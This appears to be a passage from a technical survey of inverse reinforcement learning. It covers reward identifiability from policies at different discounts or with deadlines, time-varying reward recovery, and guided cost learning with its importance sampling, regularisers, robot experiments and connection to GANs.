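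Cao and colleagues tested the idea on an environment with 10 states, 5 actions, and a randomly drawn reward and transitions. They computed the soft-optimal policy at a discount of 0.95, then searched from six random starting points for a reward and a value function that reproduce it. The reward has 50 entries, but the policy fixes only 40 numbers. The search matched the policy almost perfectly but did not find the true reward. It used the exact policy and transitions, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. When they added the soft-optimal policy at a discount of 0.25, the search recovered the reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large, and Cao and colleagues attribute them to the optimiser.

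These two discounts are far apart. An agent looks about 20 steps ahead at 0.95 and hardly past the next step at 0.25. How different the environments have to be in practice depends on how well the observer can estimate the policies. According to the paper, the method is stable only if the linear system is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the policies do not become large errors in $v$. The theorem applies equally to discounts of 0.9 and 0.5 and to discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, but in the two rooms the second pair requires far more data. With 0.9 and 0.5, the room-lover's share of pulls towards B falls from 90% to 77%, and about 65 pulls at each discount would distinguish him from a lever-lover at two standard errors. With 0.9 and 0.89, his share falls from 90% to 89.8%, and the same confidence takes about 150,000 pulls at each.

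It is also hard to observe the same person with two different discount factors. An observer would more likely compare a patient person with a less patient one, and would have to assume that they want the same things. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2024 result by Yao and others that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as the reward. The observer then doesn't need to know the discount factors in advance, but must still assume that the experts share a reward. Changing the dynamics is easier, at least in a laboratory or a simulator.

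### Deadlines

A single demonstrator with a deadline can provide the second environment, because his situation changes as time runs out. Suppose he starts in room A and pulls a lever twice, collecting the reward of the room he is in at each pull, and the episode ends after the second pull. If he values being in room B, he heads for B with probability 0.9 on the first pull, as before. On the second pull he has nothing to gain by moving, so he pulls each lever with probability 0.5. If he instead prefers a particular lever, he pulls it with probability 0.9 both times.

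Kuno Kim and three co-authors proved a general result of this kind in 2021, for deterministic dynamics, and Cao and his co-authors extended it to random dynamics and to a known reward for the final state. The last pull reveals the immediate rewards in each state up to one number per state, since no future is left to confuse them with. The earlier pulls have to supply those numbers. They can do so, up to a constant, under the following conditions:

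- The reward is the same at every time step.
- The demonstrator can reach every state from the start in one common number of steps.
- The possible action sequences are varied enough. For each sequence, write down the expected discounted time it spends in each state. These lists must span as many dimensions as there are states.

If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state has an action that leaves the agent there, the last two conditions hold as soon as the horizon exceeds the number of steps to the farthest state. In the two rooms, a horizon of two pulls is enough. Without such an action, the conditions still hold over a longer horizon if the start has two round trips whose lengths have no common factor. The two-floor building again does not meet them, because every round trip in it takes an even number of steps.

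A demonstrator with a deadline has a different policy at every time step, so the observer needs many recordings of the same task, whereas one long recording would be enough without a deadline. The observer must also know when the demonstrator thinks the task ends and how much the demonstrator values the final state. An observer who gets the deadline wrong will misread how the policy changes near the end.

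### Few switches or few features

When the reward can change over time, the number of free values grows to one per state per time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest reward that fits, under either of two definitions of simplicity.

One assumption is that the reward stays constant most of the time and switches rarely, as it might for an animal that explores, gets thirsty, drinks and goes home. An algorithm works backwards, finding the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain, placing a switch at its start, and repeating the search on what is left. This provably gives the fewest possible switches in polynomial time. Another assumption is that the reward at every time step is a mixture of a few unknown features. The rewards for all time steps then form the columns of a matrix,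 and the method looks for the lowest-rank matrix consistent with the behaviour. Minimising rank is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, the standard convex substitute.

The test of the first method used a five-by-five grid with a horizon of 50 steps, where the unrestricted problem has 1,250 free parameters. The true reward switched five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches in each of ten trials. Given recorded trajectories instead, it needed 8 million to find all five. It found an average of 3.5 switches with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. With less data, the method recovers a simpler reward, missing switches rather than inventing them. But 8 million trajectories for 25 cells is far more than anyone could collect from a person.

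They tested the second method on transfer. Each competing method inferred a reward from the exact policy in an open grid, and they trained an agent on that reward in two altered grids. One had walls, and the other had sticky cells where every action fails 80% of the time. The table gives the log-likelihood of trajectories from an agent with the true reward, so figures closer to zero are better.

| What the agent uses | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
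|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward from the rank method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Reward from an earlier time-varying method | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Reward from maximum-entropy IRL | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The rank method comes close to the true reward in both grids. Its assumption held in this test, because the true reward was a mixture of two features. Maximum-entropy IRL does worse than copying the old policy, though it was at a disadvantage because it had to explain a changing reward with a constant one. Shehab and colleagues prove that their switching algorithm returns a simplest reward, but the observer has to assume beforehand that the demonstrator's own reward is a simplest one.

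### Equalities and inequalities

All this concerns a demonstrator whose noise fits the maximum-entropy model. For a perfectly optimal demonstrator who covers every state, the inequalities that define the feasible reward set amount to

$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') - c(s,a),$$

where $v$ is any function of the state and $c(s,a)$ is the cost of a mistake, which is zero for the actions he takes and any non-negative number for those he avoids. The soft-optimal formula is the same, with $-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ in place of $c(s,a)$. Maximum entropy thus fills in the costs from the frequencies. In the two rooms it puts the cost of the wrong lever at 2.30, where the constraints allow any cost from zero upwards.

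On the 16-by-16 grid with five actions, a perfect demonstrator leaves 256 values of $v$ and 1,024 costs free, for a total of 1,280 dimensions. A soft-optimal demonstrator leaves only the 256 values of $v$ free. The entropy assumption determines the 1,024 costs, so they are only as reliable as its noise model. The free values of $v$ cause the errors when the dynamics change. A perfect demonstrator in the two rooms is also compatible with a reward of zero for his usual levers and −1 for the others. An agent trained on that reward would stay in the rewired room A forever.

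Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use one formula for the cases with and without entropy regularisation. The rewards that make a demonstrator optimal are the gradient of the regulariser at his occupancy measure plus the normal cone there. Without a regulariser, the gradient term vanishes and the feasible reward set is the normal cone. With entropy regularisation, the gradient is $\alpha\log\pi$, up to shaping. The demonstrator then takes every action with positive probability, so his occupancy measure is never on the boundary of the polytope and the normal cone contains only the shaping directions.

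The equalities therefore come from entropy specifically, and other regularisers can bring back the inequalities. In one of their examples, an agent has a single state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. With entropy, it takes the better action 88% of the time, and an observer can infer the reward gap of 2 exactly. With a penalty on the squared probabilities, it takes the better action every time, and the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1.

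Safety constraints have the same effect even with entropy. Suppose a rule limits the better action to three quarters of all choices. The agent would take it 88% of the time without the rule but takes it 75% of the time with it, so any reward gap of 1.10 or more explains its behaviour. An observer who doesn't know about the rule will infer a gap of exactly 1.10. If the rule is then lifted, the observer will still predict 75%, but the agent will take the better action 88% of the time.

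## Guided cost learning

Maximum-entropy IRL needs the partition function $Z$, and the dynamic program that computes it visits every state and uses every transition probability. This is infeasible for a seven-joint robot arm that has to push a peg into a hole. The arm's state consists of 26 numbers (the joint angles, the positions of two points on the peg, and the velocities of all of these), so a grid with only ten values per number has $10^{26}$ states. Summing over individual trajectories would take even more computation, because the controller sends 100 sets of seven torques over five seconds, and ten possible values per torque give $10^{700}$ trajectories. The transition probabilities are also unknown, since nobody has an exact model of a peg scraping across a table.

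*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) avoided both problems by estimating $Z$ from the robot's own attempts at the task. The method trains a controller on the current cost estimate and uses the controller's attempts to improve both the controller and the estimate. Cost is the negative of reward, so a good trajectory has a low cost.

### Estimating Z from samples

Let $c_\theta(\tau)$ be the total cost of a trajectory $\tau$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the cost function. The demonstrator model is the trajectory formula of 2008 for deterministic dynamics, with the sign reversed and an integral in place of the sum:

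$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}\,d\tau.$$

Taking the logarithm, changing its sign and averaging over $N$ demonstrations gives the loss to be minimised:

$$L(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log Z.$$

The first term falls when the cost of the demonstrations decreases. The second rises when the cost of any trajectory decreases, so lowering the cost of every trajectory by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

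Importance sampling estimates the integral. Choose a distribution $q$ over trajectories that one can sample from, such as the attempts of some controller, and multiply and divide by it:

$$Z = \int \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\,q(\tau)\,d\tau \;\approx\; \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$ are samples from $q$. Dividing by $q(\tau_j)$ corrects for the sampler's habits, since a trajectory that $q$ produces twice as often counts half as much each time.

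The gradient follows from the same trick. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives minus the average of $\nabla c_\theta(\tau)$ under the model $p$, and the weighted samples estimate that average:

$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \nabla c_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\nabla c_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Each descent step lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of each sample in proportion to its weight. If the cost is linear in known features, the gradient is again the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and the model's. The formula also holds for nonlinear costs. For a neural network, backpropagation computes the gradient, with a factor of $1/N$ on each demonstration and $-w_j/\sum_j w_j$ on each sample.

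When the dynamics are deterministic, the starting state and the actions determine the trajectory, so $q(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities that the controller gave to the actions it took. The calculation therefore doesn't require a model that predicts where an action would lead, though it must be possible to run the controller.

### Three trajectories

The quality of the estimate depends almost entirely on $q$. Suppose only three trajectories exist, with costs of 0, 1 and 5. Their values of $e^{-c}$ are 1, 0.368 and 0.0067, so $Z = 1.375$. The table compares three samplers. The ideal one draws each trajectory in proportion to $e^{-c}$, another draws all three trajectories equally often, and the last draws the highest-cost trajectory 98% of the time and the others 1% each.

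| Cost | $e^{-c}$ | Ideal probability | Weight, ideal sampler | Weight, equal sampler | Weight, bad sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.728 | 1.375 | 3 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.268 | 1.375 | 1.104 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0049 | 1.375 | 0.020 | 0.0069 |

The ideal sampler is $q(\tau) = e^{-c(\tau)}/Z$, so every weight $e^{-c(\tau)}/q(\tau)$ equals $Z$. The estimate therefore has no variance, and a single sample gives $Z$ exactly.

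With equal sampling, the average weight is still 1.375, but individual weights range from 0.02 to 3, and reducing the standard error to 10% of $Z$ takes about 80 samples. The bad sampler needs about 5,900. With ten samples, it usually underestimates $Z$. There is an 82% chance that all ten are the worst trajectory, which gives an estimate of 0.0069, about 200 times too small.

This kind of error also corrupts the cost. Suppose the demonstrator takes the three trajectories 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, and the three costs are free parameters. The gradient for each cost is the demonstrator's share minus the model's share, which gives $-0.23$, $0.13$ and $0.10$. A descent step raises the first trajectory's cost and lowers the other two, and learning stops when the shares match. If all ten samples happen to be the worst trajectory, the estimated model shares are 0, 0 and 1. The first two costs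 then fall at every step without limit, because the estimated shares of those trajectories stay at 0 even after their costs have become too low.

Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, derive how many samples any estimator needs to approximate the partition function $Z$. If only the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the sampler is known, the number needed to get within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $Z$ grows exponentially in that divergence divided by $\varepsilon$. Drawing more samples is therefore a poor remedy for a sampler that is far from the target. In IRL the target also changes during learning, because $e^{-c_\theta}$ changes whenever the cost does, so a sampler that was good at the start may be useless later.

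The ideal sampler is unavailable at first because computing its probabilities requires $Z$. Under deterministic dynamics, however, it is the soft-optimal policy for the current cost, which reinforcement learning can approximate by trial and error.

### Where earlier methods drew their samples

Two groups had estimated $Z$ from samples five years earlier, using linear costs. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy, for example one that picks actions uniformly at random. They look for the trajectory distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline's distribution $Q$, among those whose expected feature totals lie within a margin of the demonstrator's. The margins come from Hoeffding's bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its expectation, so the margins are wider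 when there are fewer demonstrations. The solution is $P(\tau) = Q(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}/Z$, where $f(\tau)$ holds the discounted feature totals and $\theta$ the reward weights.

This formula contains the dynamics, because $Q(\tau)$ is the probability of the actions under the baseline, $U(\tau)$, times the probability of the transitions, $D(\tau)$. Suppose that the samples come from some policy that gives the actions in $\tau$ probability $\pi(\tau)$. The density of a sample is then $D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)$, and the weight becomes

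$$\frac{D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)} = \frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}.$$

The unknown transition probabilities cancel, so the method works for random dynamics without a model of them. It still has the trajectory model's mistake about chance, so the fitted distribution may assign a higher probability to winning a fair gamble than any agent could achieve.

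Boularias and colleagues tested relative entropy IRL on a simulated racetrack, where it learned a reward close to the true one from ten demonstrations, as did a maximum-entropy method that first estimated the dynamics. On a 50-by-50 grid with random starting points, the method that estimated the dynamics never learned the high reward at the goal, because its model was too inaccurate. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the true one with ten randomly sampled trajectories. Boularias and colleagues also applied it to 17 recorded movements of a person playing ball-in-a-cup, a game whose dynamics they considered too hard to model. A random policy visits much of the state space in the grid and the racetrack, but random torques on a seven-joint arm almost never put a peg into a hole.

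The other group sampled close to the demonstrations. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, generated 50 noisy copies of a demonstrated trajectory and treated these and the demonstration as the only possible trajectories, which makes $Z$ an ordinary sum. After each fit, they computed the optimal trajectory for the current cost, added it to the set and fitted again. They tested this on a simulated point moving in a plane, with six known cost features, and called their results preliminary. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, applied path integral IRL to robot grasping. They required only that each demonstration have a lower cost than nearby trajectories, and used an L1 penalty to select features.

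Samples near the demonstrations keep the computation manageable but seldom include instructive failures. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) compared a path integral method that used 20 fixed local samples with their own method, which solves the control problem under the current cost in every round and uses the solution as a sample. A simulated point mass had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The local method did not learn to avoid the obstacles in any of three layouts, while their own method converged in two to six rounds. On a simulated seven-joint arm, their method used 14 samples in all. The early ones went straight through the obstacles, which noisy copies of a careful demonstration never do, and the method used those collisions to improve the cost function. Sampling may not explain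 the whole difference in results, because the methods differ in other ways, and removing the new method's step-size rule or its penalty on large weights made it much worse. The costs were also linear in features that the researchers had chosen, and the solver knew the dynamics.

### The algorithm of 2016

Finn and colleagues draw their samples from a controller that they keep improving on the current cost. Their main loop is:

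1. Start with a controller that moves at random around the initial state, or with one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller on the robot and record its trajectories.
3. Add these to all the samples collected so far.
4. Update the cost with the whole collection.
5. Improve the controller on the updated cost, using only the newest trajectories, and return to step 2.

Guided cost learning returns both a cost function and a controller. It improves the controller by one step per cost update, whereas maximum margin planning solves a full planning problem at every step. Learning the cost therefore takes little more robot time than learning the task.

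Each controller sets the torque at every time step to a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, with coefficients that vary between time steps. Finn and colleagues improve these controllers without knowing the dynamics, using a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. It fits a linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the newest trajectories. For linear dynamics and a quadratic approximation of the cost, the linear-quadratic regulator algorithm computes the best controller in one backward pass.

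The linear models are accurate only near the trajectories they were fitted to, and an unconstrained update to the controller may move the arm outside that region. The update therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new controller's trajectory distribution and the old one's. This limit also keeps the controller from changing too much in response to the learned cost in early rounds, when that cost is unreliable.

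Fitting the dynamics models also takes data. With 26 state variables and seven torques, a separate regression for each time step would need at least 34 trajectories per round. Finn and colleagues collected five per round in simulation. This was enough because they fitted a rough dynamics model to the trajectories from all rounds and used it as a prior for each regression.

The controller minimises the expected cost minus its own entropy, $\mathbb{E}_q[c_\theta(\tau)] - H(q)$. Substituting $c_\theta(\tau) = -\log p(\tau) - \log Z$ shows what this does:

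$$\mathbb{E}_q[c_\theta(\tau)] - H(q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p) - \log Z.$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$, the best controller's trajectories follow $p$ exactly, which makes it the ideal sampler. Without the entropy term, the controller would produce only the lowest-cost trajectory. In the example with three trajectories, it would always draw the one with cost 0, every weight would be 1, and the estimate would be $Z = 1$, which is wrong but has zero variance.

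A related failure can occur even with the entropy term. Suppose there are two equally good ways around an obstacle. A controller with Gaussian noise around a single path can cover only one of them. If it covers that one perfectly, every weight equals $Z/2$, so the estimate is half the true value even though the weights don't vary. The divergence that the controller minimises is then only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Block and Shetty's bound uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from the target to the sampler, which is infinite.

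### Weights and demonstrations in the sample

Guided cost learning updates the cost function with a stochastic gradient method. Each step draws a random batch of demonstrations and a random batch of samples, adds the demonstrations to the sample batch, computes the gradient and updates the cost parameters.

The first is the weighting of samples that come from different controllers. Suppose an early controller was the bad sampler of the example and happened to draw the best trajectory, which it does one time in a hundred. Divided by its own probability, this draw gets a weight of 100 and swamps everything else. Finn and colleagues instead divide by the average density over all $k$ controllers used so far:

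$$L(\theta) \approx \frac1N\sum_i c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log\frac1M\sum_j z_j\,e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}, \qquad z_j = \Big[\tfrac1k\sum_{\kappa=1}^k q_\kappa(\tau_j)\Big]^{-1}.$$

If the second controller is the ideal sampler, the average probability of that trajectory is 0.37 and its weight is 2.7. The estimate remains correct on average, and a trajectory gets a very large weight only if every controller was unlikely to produce it.

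Aghasadeghi and Bretl, and Kalakrishnan and colleagues, had left out the importance weights. This causes an error once the sampler follows the cost. The ideal sampler already draws trajectories in proportion to $e^{-c}$, so multiplying by $e^{-c}$ again without dividing by the sampling density $q$ counts the preference for low-cost trajectories twice, as if the model were $e^{-2c}$. To match the demonstrations, the learned cost then has to be half as steep as the true one, and a controller trained on it produces trajectories that vary too much.

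Finn and colleagues observed this in a test with 40 demonstrations drawn from four known distributions over the paths of a moving point. Without weights, the learned trajectories had about the right average but far too much variance. Without the entropy term, they had the right average but no variance. The complete method came closest to the true distribution, with a divergence of 231, or 273 when it also had to estimate the density of the demonstrations. This fit is better than the alternatives but not tight, though Finn and colleagues call it very close. Over 100 time steps, a divergence of 231 is 2.3 per step, equivalent to shifting a bell curve by a little more than two standard deviations.

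Guided cost learning also adds the demonstrations to the sample batch used to estimate $Z$. The paper reports that without this step, the loss can fall without limit when batches are small, and in practice often does. If no sample lies near a demonstration, reducing the demonstration's cost by 10 reduces the loss by 10 and leaves the estimate of $Z$ unchanged, so the cost can keep falling. Once the demonstration is in the batch, the estimate of $Z$ includes its $e^{-c}$. Any further cut in its cost then raises $\log Z$ by almost the same amount, which keeps the loss from falling without limit.

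This requires a density for the demonstrations, which is unknown for human movements. Finn and colleagues approximate it with a single Gaussian fitted to the demonstrated trajectories. The approximation did little harm in the moving-point test, but there the true distributions were Gaussian.

The update is hard to carry out while demonstrations are still arriving, because the loss contains the logarithm of a sum over all samples. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) assumes that costs and sampling densities are bounded, replaces the loss with an upper bound that is a plain sum over time, and updates the cost after each new observation. The bound compares the average cost of the demonstrations with the average cost of the samples, all equally weighted. Its gradient matches that of guided cost learning when the sampler is ideal, because guided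 cost learning then also weights the samples equally. Otherwise the two gradients differ, and a learner can reduce the bound without increasing the likelihood.

### The cost network and its regularisers

Guided cost learning uses a neural network to represent the cost and sampling to avoid computing $Z$ explicitly. Later summaries sometimes attribute both roles to the network. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), for example, describes the method as using function approximators such as neural networks to avoid computing $Z$. In 2016 the cost network was the only network in the learning loop, and the controllers were time-varying linear-Gaussian. Later work introduced deep policies, linked the method to generative adversarial networks, and applied it to language models, as in *rePIRL* (2026).

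The cost has the form

$$c_\theta(x_t,u_t) = \lVert A\,y_t + b\rVert^2 + w_u\lVert u_t\rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the torques, and $y_t$ a set of 20 to 100 features that the network computes from the state. The matrix $A$, the vector $b$ and the network's weights are learned, while the torque penalty $w_u$ is fixed in advance. In the simulated tasks the network had two hidden layers of up to 52 units, and the whole cost had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. A reviewer objected to the word "deep" in the paper's title on these grounds. Training starts with the network set to copy its input, so the first cost is a simple quadratic function of the state.

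Twenty or thirty demonstrations cannot determine thousands of parameters. Finn and colleagues judged the usual penalties on the size of the weights insufficient, because a small change in one weight of a network may matter much more than a large change in another. They penalise the behaviour of the cost along a trajectory instead. The first regulariser is

$$g_{\text{lcr}}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[c_\theta(x_{t+1}) - 2\,c_\theta(x_t) + c_\theta(x_{t-1})\big]^2,$$

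which is zero if the cost changes at a constant rate. It applies to demonstrations and samples alike and removes the rapid ups and downs that make a learned cost hard to optimise. The second applies only to demonstrations, and suits tasks that consist of reaching a goal:

$$g_{\text{mono}}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_\theta(x_t) - c_\theta(x_{t-1}) - 1)\big]^2.$$

The penalty is meant to make the cost fall steadily as the demonstrator approaches the goal. It is mild, since the cost can rise by up to 1 per step before the penalty applies.

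On simulated reaching and peg insertion, the first regulariser improved the results in all four settings that Finn and colleagues tried, and the second in three. Without the first, the arm failed to insert the peg. The regularisers also affect which cost is recovered. If a demonstrator cares only whether the plate ends up in the rack, the true cost is flat until the last moment and then drops sharply. The first regulariser penalises this shape and favours a cost that declines gradually throughout. Such a cost is easier to train on, but it implies that the demonstrator cares about every intermediate position.

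### The experiments

The simulated tasks were steering a point around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching past obstacles with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. A controller trained on a known cost function supplied the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, both extended to the same kind of neural-network cost function, and tested every method from four starting conditions. Guided cost learning did better on the harder tasks. Giving the older methods more samples generally did not help, because the extra samples came from the same fixed distribution.

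The other experiments used a PR2, a research robot whose arms accept direct torque commands. People taught it two tasks by moving its arm through them, with 25 to 30 demonstrations each according to the main text, although the appendix gives 20 for the first task. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a given slot of a dish rack. Finn and colleagues had initially written a cost for this by hand, but the resulting motion was fast and cracked a plate. In the second task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another, whose position it could find only from camera images. Success was measured as the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup.

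| Task | Cost function | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own controller | New controller trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | Neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | Neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring | Affine | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The affine cost has the same form as the network cost but no hidden layers, so it is quadratic in the state. It failed with both methods, which supports using a network for this task. Relative entropy IRL failed on both tasks even with the same network, the same demonstrations and at least as many robot trials (100 against 90 for the dish, and 150 per cup position against 75 and 130 for pouring). These results bear fairly directly on a reviewer's question about whether policy learning was necessary, or whether the older methods would do as well with a nonlinear cost.

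The tests covered only one slot for the dish and two positions for the cup. They reflect the state of the art in 2016 and show that the method could teach a real robot a contact-rich task in roughly a hundred trials, when most IRL had been applied to grids and road maps. Another reviewer wondered whether alternating between updates to the cost and the controller could get stuck in a poor local solution. No theorem rules this out for a neural-network cost, whose loss is not convex.

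### The cost as a recovered reward

The last column of the table matters most for recovering the reward itself. The algorithm achieved the 84.7% by learning a cost and a controller together, with the target cup already in its test position. When Finn and colleagues then fixed the learned cost and trained a new controller on it, only 34% of the almonds reached the cup. They report that on their most difficult tasks, rerunning the whole procedure for each new position usually worked better than reusing a cost.

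They explain that the learned costs tend to fit the demonstrations only locally. The gradient changes the cost where demonstrations or samples lie, and elsewhere the cost is whatever the network extrapolates. The controller trained alongside the cost stays in the region where the cost is sensible, but a new controller starts outside it. For such tasks they recommend keeping the controller and discarding the cost, which is a reasonable way to learn a skill but abandons the goal of inferring a reward. They add that no earlier sample-based method had learned a good global cost for these tasks either.

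The dish cost did work when reused, possibly because its network received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so the cost moved with the slot. The pouring cost instead had to locate the cup from visual features learned from 3,000 images. The dish test slot also lay between slots that people had demonstrated, which may have helped. The arm, motors and objects were the same in training and testing for both tasks, so the experiments provide little evidence about transfer to different dynamics.

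Even with unlimited samples there would be a limit to what the method recovers. In an appendix to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch consider a version of guided cost learning without restrictions, in which the reward $f_t(s,a)$ can be any function of the state, the action and the time step. They use the trajectory model that includes the transition probabilities. With temperature 1 and no discounting, a soft-optimal demonstrator and the fitted model produce a trajectory with probabilities

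$$\mu_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mu_0(s_0)}{Z}\prod_t e^{f_t(s_t,a_t)}\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The transition probabilities are the same on both sides. The two distributions agree, and the likelihood is at its maximum, when $f_t(s,a)$ equals $\log\pi_t(a\mid s)$ up to a constant for each time step. For a soft-optimal policy, that is

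$$f_t(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big] - V_t(s).$$

This difference, called the advantage, measures how much worse an action is than the soft value of the state. It is the true reward after potential shaping with the demonstrator's value function, and it equals the true reward itself only if every state is equally valuable at any given time. For the noisy demonstrator in the two rooms, the advantage is the reward of $-0.11$ and $-2.30$ on the levers, which leads an agent the wrong way after the rewiring.

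The difference in likelihood between the advantage and the true reward depends on the dynamics. If each action can lead to several states that differ enough in value, the advantage reproduces the demonstrator's trajectories in this model and the true reward does not. If the dynamics are deterministic, as guided cost learning assumes, the true reward fits exactly as well as the advantage, and so do many other shaped rewards. Which of these is learned then depends on the network's initialisation and the regularisers.

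The costs in the 2016 paper were more restricted than this. They were the same at every time step and, apart from the fixed penalty on torque, depended only on the state. Both restrictions narrow the set of rewards that fit, as in the theorems on state-only rewards and on demonstrators with deadlines. The appendix therefore describes what the method approaches as the restrictions are removed, not what the PR2 learned. That is still relevant in practice, because people usually respond to a poor fit by making the network more flexible.

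Cao and his co-authors also remark that the adaptive sampler can be seen as a way to reduce variance without changing the underlying statistical problem. This is correct with unlimited samples, because any sampler that covers all trajectories gives the same $Z$. With only a hundred trials on a robot, the sampler also determines where the cost is trained, so it strongly influences which of the many possible costs the method recovers.

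## Training the reward and the policy against each other

Guided cost learning alternates between improving a cost function and improving a controller. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for producing realistic images and other data, train in much the same way. A discriminator learns to estimate the probability that a sample is real rather than produced by a generator, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real.

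*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano et al., 2016) proves that guided cost learning is mathematically equivalent to training a generative adversarial network if the discriminator's formula includes the policy's density.

### The equivalence

Let $p(\tau)$ be the density of the demonstrations and $q(\tau)$ the density of the generator, which here is the controller. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

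$$D^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{p(\tau)+q(\tau)}.$$

An ordinary GAN trains a network to output this number directly, because nobody can compute the density of a typical image generator. A controller's density is easy to compute, so one can insert $q$ as a known quantity and learn only $p$. Writing $p$ in the maximum-entropy form gives

$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\tfrac1Z e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\tfrac1Z e^{-c_\theta(\tau)} + q(\tau)}.$$

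The log-odds of this discriminator are $-c_\theta(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$. The discriminator is an ordinary binary classifier built from a cost network, with $\log Z$ as a trainable constant and a known correction for $q$.

For the three trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 5 from the previous section, and the sampler that draws them equally often, the best discriminator outputs 0.69, 0.45 and 0.014. If the sampler becomes ideal, all three outputs become one half, but we can still recover the costs because an output of one half means that $e^{-c}/Z$ equals the known $q$.

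The equivalence concerns the discriminator's loss, which is the average of $-\log D$ over demonstrations plus the average of $-\log(1-D)$ over samples. Write $\mu$ for an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples, and $\tilde\mu(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)} + \tfrac12 q(\tau)$ for the estimate of its density. Up to a constant, the loss is

$$\log Z + \mathbb{E}_p[c_\theta(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\tau)] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\tilde\mu(\tau)].$$

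The proof then takes three steps:

1. Setting the derivative with respect to $Z$ to zero gives $Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}/\tilde\mu(\tau)\big]$. This is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, computed on a batch that includes the demonstrations.
2. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla c_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\tfrac1Z e^{-c_\theta}\nabla c_\theta/\tilde\mu\big]$. It equals the gradient of guided cost learning's loss when the importance weights are held fixed.
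3. If the generator minimises $\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D)-\log D]$, a common GAN loss, this works out as $\mathbb{E}_q[c_\theta(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\tau)] + \log Z$. That is the expected cost minus the entropy, plus a term that the generator can't affect, and it is what the controller in guided cost learning minimises.

The match is exact for a version of guided cost learning that uses the current model to estimate the density of the demonstrations. The robot experiments used a fitted Gaussian instead.

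In an ordinary GAN, the optimal discriminator changes whenever the generator does. Here the discriminator is optimal when $e^{-c_\theta}/Z = p$, regardless of the generator, which Finn and colleagues suggested could make training considerably more stable.

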